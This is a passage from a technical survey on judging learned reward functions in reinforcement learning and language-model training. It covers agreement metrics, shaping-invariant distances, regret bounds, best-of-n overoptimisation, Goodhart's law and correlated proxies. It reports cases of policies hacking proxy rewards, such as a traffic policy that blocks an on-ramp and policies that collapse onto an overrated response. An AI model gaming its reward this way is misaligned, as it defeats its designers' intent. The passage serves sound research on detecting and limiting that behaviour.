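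This mattered in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers fitted one weight, the reward for progress along the track, to 1,429 pairs of drives. Some pairs didn't fit, and under the Bradley-Terry penalty their large effect cancelled that of the other pairs, so the weight settled at 0.5. Under Soft-TAC it reached 7.0, and the resulting drivers averaged 270.7 seconds for their fastest lap, against 277.7 under Bradley-Terry. The gains elsewhere were smaller. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, Soft-TAC scored 1,011 and Bradley-Terry 991, while training on the true reward scored 2,540. Once a reward has been fitted by maximising TAC, a high TAC on the same pairs is no longer evidence that it captures what the person wants.

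### Why shaping can hide agreement

Two rewards can disagree at every step and still make the same policy best. The standard example is potential-based shaping. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its value, and γ = 1 means no discounting.

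Suppose a robot earns 1 point for picking up a parcel and 3 for delivering it. If shaping assigns a potential of 2 to the carrying state and 0 to the empty-handed state, with no discounting, picking up earns 1 + 2 = 3 points and delivering earns 3 − 2 = 1. If every step is a pickup or a delivery, the step-by-step correlation between the original and shaped rewards is −1.

Over whole runs that begin and end empty-handed, the correlation is 1. Each parcel is worth 4 points under both rewards, so runs with one, two and three deliveries return 4, 8 and 12 either way. Without discounting, the potentials in the middle of a run always cancel:

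shaped return = original return + Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the robot always started with a parcel in hand and finished without one, every return would drop by 2 and the correlation would still be 1. The correlation weakens if some runs stop while the robot is carrying a parcel, because only those runs gain 2 points. With discounting, the final potential also shrinks as runs get longer.

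A low or negative correlation between two rewards at individual steps is weak evidence that they encourage different behaviour, because shaping alone could make the correlation negative. Ma and colleagues computed their correlations between GPT-4's rewards and human-written ones step by step.

Whole-run correlations avoid the problem only when the runs start alike. If two unrelated rewards both give one starting state a huge potential, their returns will depend mostly on where each run began, and the correlation will be close to 1, or close to −1 if the potentials have opposite signs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) reported a milder case in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using a simulated task where an agent moves along a line towards a target from random starting points. One reward was a shaped version of the other, so both had the same best policies, but the paper's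 distance score for whole runs implies a correlation of only about 0.37. TAC has the same limitation. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for runs that never end, shaping is guaranteed to leave TAC unchanged only if the behaviours in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states.

### Distances that remove shaping

Gleave and colleagues designed a comparison of single steps that shaping cannot affect, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward R to a standard form. For a step from s to s′ with action a, the standard form is

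R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward on leaving s′) − (average reward on leaving s) − γ × (average reward overall).

The averages are over randomly chosen actions and next states, and the overall average also uses a random starting state. Shaping that raises or lowers the reward for leaving a state changes the average for that state by the same amount, so the two changes cancel.

The parcel robot example shows the cancellation. If the robot can also idle for 0 points, and the empty-handed and carrying states are equally likely, then under the original reward its actions earn 0.5 on average when it is empty-handed, 1.5 when it is carrying a parcel, and 1 overall. The standard form of a pickup is then 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, that of a delivery is 3 + 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 1, and that of idling is −1. Under the shaped reward, the averages for the two states swap, and the same calculation gives 1, 1 and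 −1.

EPIC then removes differences in scale by computing the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms. It reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when ρ = 1, about 0.71 when ρ = 0, and 1 when ρ = −1.

A small distance limits how much true reward is lost by using the best policy for the learned reward. For finite sets of states and actions, the regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

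where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K depends on the coverage distribution, meaning the mix of steps on which EPIC computes the correlation. If a step is common under one of the two best policies but rare in that mix, K is large.

The guarantee is loose in practice. When every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200 whatever the learned reward. The bound is at least 1,600 × K × distance. Even when K is 1, its lowest possible value, the bound is below 200 only for distances under 0.125, which correspond to correlations above about 0.97.

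In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues measured the EPIC distance from the true reward to four learned rewards and to "Mirage", a reward they built to fool EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. The distances below use steps from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. The last column gives the average true return of policies trained on each reward.

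| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.19 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

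For the four learned rewards, the distance distinguishes the good from the bad regardless of which steps are used to compute it. On steps from the random or expert policy, Mirage has a smaller distance than any learned reward, but it trains a policy about as bad as the worst of them. Only the mixture visits the false goal often enough for the distance to reflect this, because the expert's actions take the agent past the wall and the random actions then move it off the direct route.

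A second weakness of EPIC is that it averages the learned reward over randomly paired states, so it includes steps that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The learned reward was not trained on anything like this, so its value there is practically arbitrary, but it still affects the distance.

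Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment. If S′ is a state reachable from s, and S″ a state reachable from s′, the standard form becomes

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where A is a random action. Shaping cancels as before, and nearly all the steps are possible or close to it. The exception is the last term, which joins two nearby states that may not be one step apart. DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC in simulations of several agents navigating and of a robot arm. The cost is that researchers need to know or learn how the environment responds to actions.

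Whether impossible steps should count depends on where the reward will be used. Gleave and colleagues include them because a step that is impossible in the training environment may become possible in another one. The value that a hand-written reward assigns to such a step is useful information, but the value from a neural network may be noise if its training data included nothing similar.

A new environment can also make an agent take moves that were possible before but that the best policy avoided. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid worlds, two rewards lead to the same best path as long as every move succeeds. When the agent may slip, it does best under one of them by accepting a small penalty to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27 even without slipping, because EPIC compares them on every possible move, not only those on the best path.

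Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticised both measures and proposed a family of replacements, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. These remove shaping, and also a second difference that doesn't matter in a fixed environment. Suppose one reward gives 2 points if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while another gives 1 point either way. Every policy gets the same average return under both. EPIC and DARD don't remove this difference, but a STARC metric does, by averaging over the next states that an action can actually lead to. One version replaces the reward of a step with the average of

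R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The metric then divides each result by its overall size, to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds regret from both sides. If a policy change looks like an improvement under the learned reward, the true loss is at most

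U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also always some pair of policies whose loss reaches a fixed fraction of the same product. A small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret.

EPIC has no such lower bound, and Skalse and colleagues argue that its upper bound wrongly measures loss relative to the size of the reward, ‖R‖, which can be large even when the best and worst policies have nearly equal returns. A loss that is small relative to ‖R‖ may then be close to the largest possible loss. Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD, and its distance can be positive for two rewards that differ only on impossible steps.

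Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric above. STARC's result is a real improvement, but these environments are small enough for exact calculation. In Reacher, a simulated arm, they had to use samples to estimate the STARC distance. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose distance should be 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order was right, but a reader could not tell from the 0.90 alone that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

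### Narrow ranges and pooled data

A formula shows how strongly the spread of quality among the trajectories affects a correlation. Suppose a learned reward equals the true return plus random error, and the error is equally large for good and bad runs. If the correlation is ρ over the full set of runs, and someone keeps only runs whose true returns have u times the original spread, the new correlation is

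ρ′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

With ρ = 0.90 and u = 0.25, the correlation is 0.225 / √0.2406, or 0.46. For example, true returns might have a standard deviation of 20 metres in one set of runs and 5 metres in another, with a reward error of about 9.7 metres in both. That error is small relative to 20 metres but large relative to 5, so the correlation looks excellent in the first set and poor in the second, even though the reward is equally accurate in both.

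Switching to rank statistics doesn't help. If the returns follow a normal distribution, Kendall's tau falls from 0.71 to 0.30 in the same example, and the share of correctly ordered pairs falls from 86% to 65%. Conversely, adding some very poor runs to a test set raises the correlation even though the learned reward hasn't improved.

A narrower range of returns probably lowers the correlation in Gleave and colleagues' maze. On runs by the random policy, the whole-run distance for the reward fitted to preferences implies a correlation of about 0.999 with the true return. On the expert's runs, which are much more alike, it implies about 0.74. The expert also visits different places, so the narrower range may not be the whole explanation. Such correlations are much easier to judge if researchers also report the spread of the true returns, or the typical error in the units of the true reward.

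Pooling can produce a strong correlation out of nothing. Take four runs from an early checkpoint, a saved version of the policy, and four from a late one:

| Checkpoint | True returns | Learned returns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Late | 11, 11, 13, 13 | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 0 |
| Both together | | | 0.96 |

This reward only distinguishes late runs from early ones. The pooled correlation looks almost perfect, but the reward would give a policy at either checkpoint no useful information about which of its own runs were better. Pooling different tasks can also produce a misleadingly high correlation if the reward only distinguishes between tasks. Computing the correlation within each checkpoint or task first avoids this problem.

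For language models, pooling responses across prompts can also make a good reward look bad. People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine whether a response to one prompt should score higher than a response to another. A reward might add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 5 for another prompt. This could lower the correlation across prompts without changing the ranking of responses to any one prompt.

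### Does a higher TAC go with a better policy?

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports both kinds of result for the same methods. Its method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". R4 takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks the trajectories by learned return, and adjusts the reward to reduce the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the learned ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

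They compared R4 with another rating method, RbRL, and with three methods that learn from pairwise preferences: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. They used the true reward to simulate the labels. For three simulated robots, they plotted learned returns against true returns from a single training run and concluded that R4 captured a meaningful relationship in every case. They also computed the average TAC between the learned and true rewards on trajectories encountered during training. The table lists these scores beside the average true return of each method's policies at the end of training.

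| Method | Walker-walk: TAC | Return | Cheetah-run: TAC | Return | Humanoid-stand: TAC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30.3 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 4.9 |
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537.0 |

In Walker-walk, the methods have the same order by TAC as by return, so Kendall's tau between the two is 1. In Cheetah-run, tau is −0.2 because the order of the top four methods is reversed. Of these four, PEBBLE has the highest TAC and the lowest return, while R4 has the lowest TAC and by far the highest return. In Humanoid-stand, tau is 0.6. The two methods with the highest TAC also have the highest returns, and the other three hardly learned anything, so their order means little.

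The Cheetah-run reversal is less striking among the three preference methods, because their returns differ by less than they vary between runs. R4's result is harder to dismiss. Kharyal and colleagues don't specify whether they scored every method on the same trajectories. They may have used different ones, in which case a policy that improved quickly would have mostly good trajectories, and that narrow range could lower its TAC. But R4 also did well in Walker-walk and had the highest TAC there, so this can't be a general rule. Across the three tasks, a TAC near zero went with poor policies, but a difference between 0.60 and 0.88 didn't indicate which policy would be better.

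Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (September 2026) argue in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* for judging rewards by TAC rather than by policy performance. Their test tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling cars on a motorway. Training any policy on these tasks takes a lot of computation, and finding the best one is infeasible. They also point out that a policy's score reflects only the behaviour the reward ranks highest, whereas TAC covers the whole ranking. Finally, they aim to produce rewards that match the true objective rather than rewards that are easy to train on.

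TAC distinguished between the methods. On one version of the insulin task, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goal had a TAC of 0.27. TAC was 0.85 when a language model used the same description to label preferences between imagined trajectories and a program fitted the reward to those labels.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' argument requires the test trajectories to form a "sufficiently large and diverse set". They used 500 trajectories that share a starting state, which removes the effect of shaping. However, all 500 came from checkpoints of a policy being trained on the true reward, so the set may contain none of the odd behaviour that a flawed reward would encourage. In the experiments that simulated preferences from the true reward, they also fitted the simulated labeller to the true ranking of these same 500 trajectories, which makes those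 scores a less independent test. The insulin figures above don't have this problem, because a language model supplied the labels.

Even on a large set of trajectories, TAC can be high when a reward makes the errors that matter most in training. A reward that orders 499 of 500 trajectories perfectly but puts the worst one at the top gets only 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, so its TAC is 0.992. A policy that succeeded in maximising this reward would reproduce the worst trajectory in the set.

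## Why can a reward that agrees with the truth on its training data mislead a policy?

A short derivation bounds the regret of a policy trained on a learned reward by the reward's average error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data.

### From reward error to regret

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average learned reward, after putting the learned reward on the same scale as the true one. Let π* be the policy with the highest J, and π̂ the policy with the highest Ĵ. Each trajectory counts as one item with one reward, like a language model's response. The regret of π̂ is then

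J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

≤ (mean absolute error under π*) + (mean absolute error under π̂).

The first line adds and subtracts the same quantities. The second drops the middle bracket, which can't be positive because no policy has a higher Ĵ than π̂. The third replaces the remaining differences with the average size of the errors. The second line implies that regret arises only when the learned reward is too low for what the best policy does or too high for what the trained policy does. Too low a reward for a response that neither policy produces adds no regret.

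A test set drawn from the training distribution D measures neither of these errors. To get from D to a policy π, each response's error needs a weight equal to its density ratio π(y)/D(y). A response that makes up 1% of the data and 20% of the policy's output has a ratio of 20. This gives

error under π = average over D of [ratio × |error|] ≤ (largest ratio) × (mean absolute error on D).

If the policy produces something that never occurs in D, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. No method can fix this from the data alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general version for prediction problems: two versions of the truth can agree on all the data and disagree outside it, and no learner can be right about both.

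The largest ratio is often too pessimistic. If training makes a one-in-a-million response a thousand times more common, the largest ratio is 1,000, but that response is still only 0.1% of the output. The chi-squared version of the bound uses an average instead:

error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error on D).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from D, and 1 + χ² is the average over D of the squared ratio. In the one-in-a-million case the first factor is only about 1.4, but the second factor gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does.

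Both versions depend on coverage, meaning how well the training distribution represents what the policy produces. This dependence is a real limit and does not come from a crude proof. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied methods that draw responses from a base policy and use an imperfect reward to choose one. Let ε be the reward's root mean squared error on the base policy's responses, and let C be the value of 1 + χ² for a good policy they would like to match. For any method, and any value of C from 16 up to the largest the base policy allows, they proved that there is a case where the regret is at least

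¼ × √C × ε.

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.125. Drawing more samples cannot remove the loss because the method never observes the true reward.

### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a language model has 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learned reward matches the true reward on every response except the worst, which it scores 2 instead of 0.

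A policy that fully maximises this learned reward gives the worst response every time, even though the reward does very well on the usual measures. Its Pearson correlation with the true reward is about 0.98. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%, because it misorders only the 999 pairs that contain the bad response, out of 499,500. A scatter plot of 100 random responses would omit the bad one nine times in ten, and it would take about 3,000 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including it.

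A gentler way to use the reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If the bad response is among the n, it wins. Otherwise the pick is the best of n good draws. The average true reward is therefore about

0.999ⁿ × n / (n + 1).

| Samples (n) | Chance of drawing the bad response | Average learned reward of the pick | Average true reward of the pick |
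|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 1.99 | 0.01 |

The true reward peaks at n = 31 and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. At n = 1,000, the selected response is worse on average than a random one.

The inequality shows how such a small average error can mislead a policy. The learned reward is wrong by 2 on one response in 1,000, so its mean absolute error is 0.002. A policy that always gives that bad response has a density ratio of 1,000 on it, so the bound on the policy's average error is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. The chi-squared version uses the mean squared error, 0.004, and gives the same bound, √1,000 × √0.004 = 2. The learned reward makes no error on the best response, so the bound on regret is also 2, while the actual regret is 1.

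*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward with no pairwise errors can have an arbitrarily large squared error, the quantity used in the bound, and that a small squared error doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error. For example, multiplying every gap between scores by ten can make the squared error large, but it keeps the ranking the same, so it doesn't harm a policy that always picks the top response. Tiny random errors can put nearly tied responses in the wrong order while the squared error stays small, which is also fairly harmless. The paper also proves that pairwise error, even combined with a measure of the divergence between policies, cannot bound the expected regret for all problems.

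### Why optimisation raises the ratio

Optimisation makes responses with a high learned reward more common. A response can have a high learned reward because it is good or because the reward overrates it, so the most overrated responses tend to have the fastest proportional growth in frequency.

In best-of-n sampling, the ratio can never exceed n, since a response can win only if it is among the samples. The bad response reaches a ratio of 632 at n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to bound the regret of best-of-n. Ignoring constant factors, their bound is

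R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √n × ε,

where R is the highest possible true reward. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. They proved that in some cases the regret really does grow in proportion to √n × ε, up to logarithmic factors, so a more careful analysis could not remove the second term.

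Language model training usually limits the policy's movement with a penalty on the KL divergence, the average over the policy's responses of the logarithm of the density ratio. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ the starting policy, Zhao derives the best policy for the penalised objective as

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(learned reward / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio thus grows exponentially with the learned reward. In the 1,000-response example, the bad response scores 1 point more than the best one, so its ratio is exp(1/β) times as large. At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, and the bad response makes up 1.7% of the output. At β = 0.2 its share is 43%, and at β = 0.1 it is over 99%. Halving the penalty twice is therefore enough to take the policy from mostly sensible responses to almost nothing but the worst one.

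Above a threshold, a penalty on the chi-squared divergence makes the ratio grow only linearly with the learned reward. With the best choice of β, the average true reward in this example is 0.88 under a chi-squared penalty and 0.68 under a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues built a sampling method on the chi-squared penalty and proved that, with the right β, it matches their lower bound up to a constant factor. Finding that β requires knowing the reward's error and the coverage, which a designer may not know. If either penalty is weak enough, the policy collapses onto the bad response.

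### Selecting noise and leaving the data

Researchers often discuss these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, two of which require only selection by an imperfect measure.

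In regressional Goodhart, the learned reward equals the true reward plus a random error, so choosing responses with a high learned reward also tends to select high errors. Suppose the true reward and the error follow normal distributions with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average then has, on average, a true reward 2 points above average and an error of 2. The score is too high, but a response scoring 6 would still be better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the estimate for the noise. The correction depends on the shape of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normal errors have only a weak effect, but that errors with heavy enough tails can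 make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to a region where the old relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen, one of which is that the fitted model is too simple but its errors are small on the original data. For example, suppose an answer's quality is 10L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, and the lengths of the training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words. Length alone then has a correlation of 0.998 with quality on the training data, so a reward that simply rises with length looks nearly perfect. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000, while the learned reward keeps rising.

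The other way is a change of regime, in which a model that is correct in the original region is wrong elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind is faster than it can tolerate. Below that speed, its readings may predict wind damage well, and no amount of data from calm days would reveal the problem.

A researcher can use held-out data from the training distribution to estimate how noisy a reward is, and so predict regressional effects in advance. The same data may contain no sign of an extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

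The 1,000-response example can be either. Someone who knows all 1,000 scores would see the selection of one unusually large error, while someone who has seen only 100 good ones would see a straight-line relation that breaks outside the data.

The other two mechanisms involve an intervention or another agent. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because of something else, so raising the measure directly doesn't raise the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example that informative answers tend to be long, but a policy trained to write longer answers may not write better ones. They expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do that, and cautioned that their results might not extend to models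 that could.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines how a reward can agree with the truth on the data but fail in training. A proxy is any reward, learned or written by hand, that stands in for the true one. The definition compares the two rewards over the states and actions that a base policy visits, where the base policy might be the one that generated the training data. If their Pearson correlation there is a positive number r, the reward is an r-correlated proxy. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

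The first condition excludes rewards that were poor measures from the start. Training on the true reward with its sign reversed would also produce a terrible policy, but nobody would call this a good measure breaking down. The second condition gives a natural threshold for failure, because if the trained policy does worse than the base policy, the designer would have been better off without the training.

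One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, which let motorway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the data from ordinary driving contained little information about this case.

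Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward there, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. In the 1,000-response example, the mean squared error is 0.004 and the variance is 0.0835, so ε is 0.048 and the correlation must be at least 0.952. It is actually 0.976. Accurate fitting therefore produces a correlated proxy, but this one is hackable, because maximising it lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.

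Their main theorem limits how much can go wrong. If gains over the base policy are in units of each reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The standardised learned reward is the sum of r times the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Another policy can raise the remainder's mean only by moving away from the base policy, and the square-root term is the largest possible increase at a given χ².

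For best-of-31 in the 1,000-response example, χ² is about 14.8, and the theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.76; the actual average is 0.94. For best-of-1,000, χ² is about 461 and the guarantee drops to 0.27. This is below the base policy's 0.5, so the theorem no longer rules out doing worse than the base policy.

The theorem suggests maximising the learned reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Whenever the right-hand side of the inequality is positive, the new policy is guaranteed to earn more true reward than the base policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a better policy exists and no policy makes the right-hand side positive. The theorem doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy unless the base policy was already near-optimal. The right penalty strength also depends on r, which designers have to guess if they can't compute the true reward.

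For tasks with many steps, χ² has to compare how often the two policies visit each state and action, not just their choices within each state. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on the choices alone, including KL and χ², can't guarantee an improvement. For a language model that writes one response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

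They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength they tried. Higher is better in every row.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
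| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Policies trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment, even though all five proxies correlated with the true reward at the start. With either a chi-squared or a KL penalty, they did better than the base policy. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was mostly small, and in the pandemic task a KL penalty that compared only the states visited did better than either (−10.24). Only the language model's proxy reward was learned, and its "true" reward was a larger reward model. The results also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally couldn't identify.

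### Shifts in prompts and shifts in responses

A language model's training distribution has two parts: which prompts people chose for labelling, and which responses the model gave to them. Either can change after the reward is fitted. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the two. Their coverage coefficient is the factor √(1 + χ²) from the chi-squared bound, and they prove that

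coverage coefficient ≤ (prompt part) × (policy part).

The prompt part is the root mean square of the ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in labelling. The policy part is the same quantity for responses to a single prompt, taken at the prompt where it is largest.

Suppose 10% of the labelled prompts were about programming, but half the prompts in use are. The ratios are 5 for programming and 0.56 for everything else, so the prompt part is √(0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.31), or about 1.67. Suppose also that on one prompt the trained policy always gives a response that the old policy gave 1% of the time, and that it has changed less on the others. The policy part is then √100 = 10, and the product is 16.7. With a root mean squared error of 0.03 on the training data, the policy's average learned reward could differ from its average true reward by as much as 0.5, on a scale from 0 to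 1.

The split is useful because the two parts need different remedies. Labelling more programming prompts lowers the prompt part. Labelling the new policy's responses, or keeping the policy closer to the old one, lowers the policy part. A KL penalty doesn't address a change in prompts. The product can be a very loose guarantee, though, because a single prompt on which the policy has moved far determines the whole policy part. Tang and colleagues also note that the squared error in the formula usually can't be computed from pairwise labels, because it requires the true reward.

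### When the labels express something else

Better coverage doesn't help if the labels reflect something other than the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for people who prefer a clip because of where it leads. A person might choose vegetables over ice cream to stay healthy, and an assistant that learns from the choice may conclude that the person enjoys vegetables.

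The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability at each step. From the intermediate state it can stay or move on to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the common state. The best policy keeps cycling through all three states.

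Let M be 20 and let the chance of leaving the common state be 1 in 100. One loop takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1. Under this reward, each loop earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. A policy trained on it therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

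Marklund and colleagues show how standard preference learning can lead to such an error. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state, which is the relative reward people expect to follow from that state under the best policy. The standard method fits people's choices as if only the rewards in the clip counted. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With the numbers above, the intermediate state gets a learned reward 18.6 higher than the common state, almost as much as the goal's 19.8. Marklund and colleagues prove that training on this reward leads to the worst policy in their example for any M above a small threshold.

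This failure involves no distributional shift, since the comparisons cover every state. The learned reward also predicts new comparisons of the same kind as well as any reward could, so only a check against the true reward would reveal the problem. A state's value would be harmless as the potential in potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent only for the change in value from one step to the next. Here the agent receives the full value at every step, so it can collect that value repeatedly by staying in the same state.

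It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The theorem covers one small example, and according to the paper, its definition of mixing up reward and value is probably too strict for real settings. The paper says trouble is expected where rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. The Atari agents that gave up points in Pong and Breakout to get easy hits on the ball look like a mild case, since hitting the ball is mainly a way to win points.

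### When agreement does carry over

The inequality also gives conditions under which a good match on the training data is enough. The simplest is a limit on the error for every response. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, each term in the regret bound is at most 0.05, so the regret is at most 0.1 however far the policy moves. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound for best-of-n that likewise grows with the reward's largest error. But the largest error is much harder to estimate from samples than the average error, and in the 1,000-response example the largest was 2 while the average was 0.002.

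Good coverage makes the average error more informative. If people label responses from the trained policy, its density ratio is close to 1, and the measured error is close to the one that matters. The training distribution must also include the responses the best policy would give. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) similarly notes that choosing among a model's samples works only if the model is likely to produce a near-optimal response. Where no response is more than C∞ times as common under the good policy as under the base policy, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n has a regret of roughly √C∞ × ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Simple sampling can therefore be close to the best possible method when coverage is strong.

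Limited optimisation helps even when the learned reward contains a serious error. Best-of-31 raised the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.94 despite the bad response. If that response had a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and the others were still spread evenly, the best n would be about 1,000, and the average true reward would reach 0.998. When errors are rarer, a policy can therefore be optimised further before the true reward starts to fall.

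All these bounds describe the worst case, in which the policy moves exactly to where the reward is wrong. A policy can also move far from the training data to where the reward happens to be right. In five of the eight Atari games in the T-REX experiments, rewards fitted to poor demonstrations still tracked the score on much better play.

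## Which experiments found rewards that passed held-out tests and trained bad policies?

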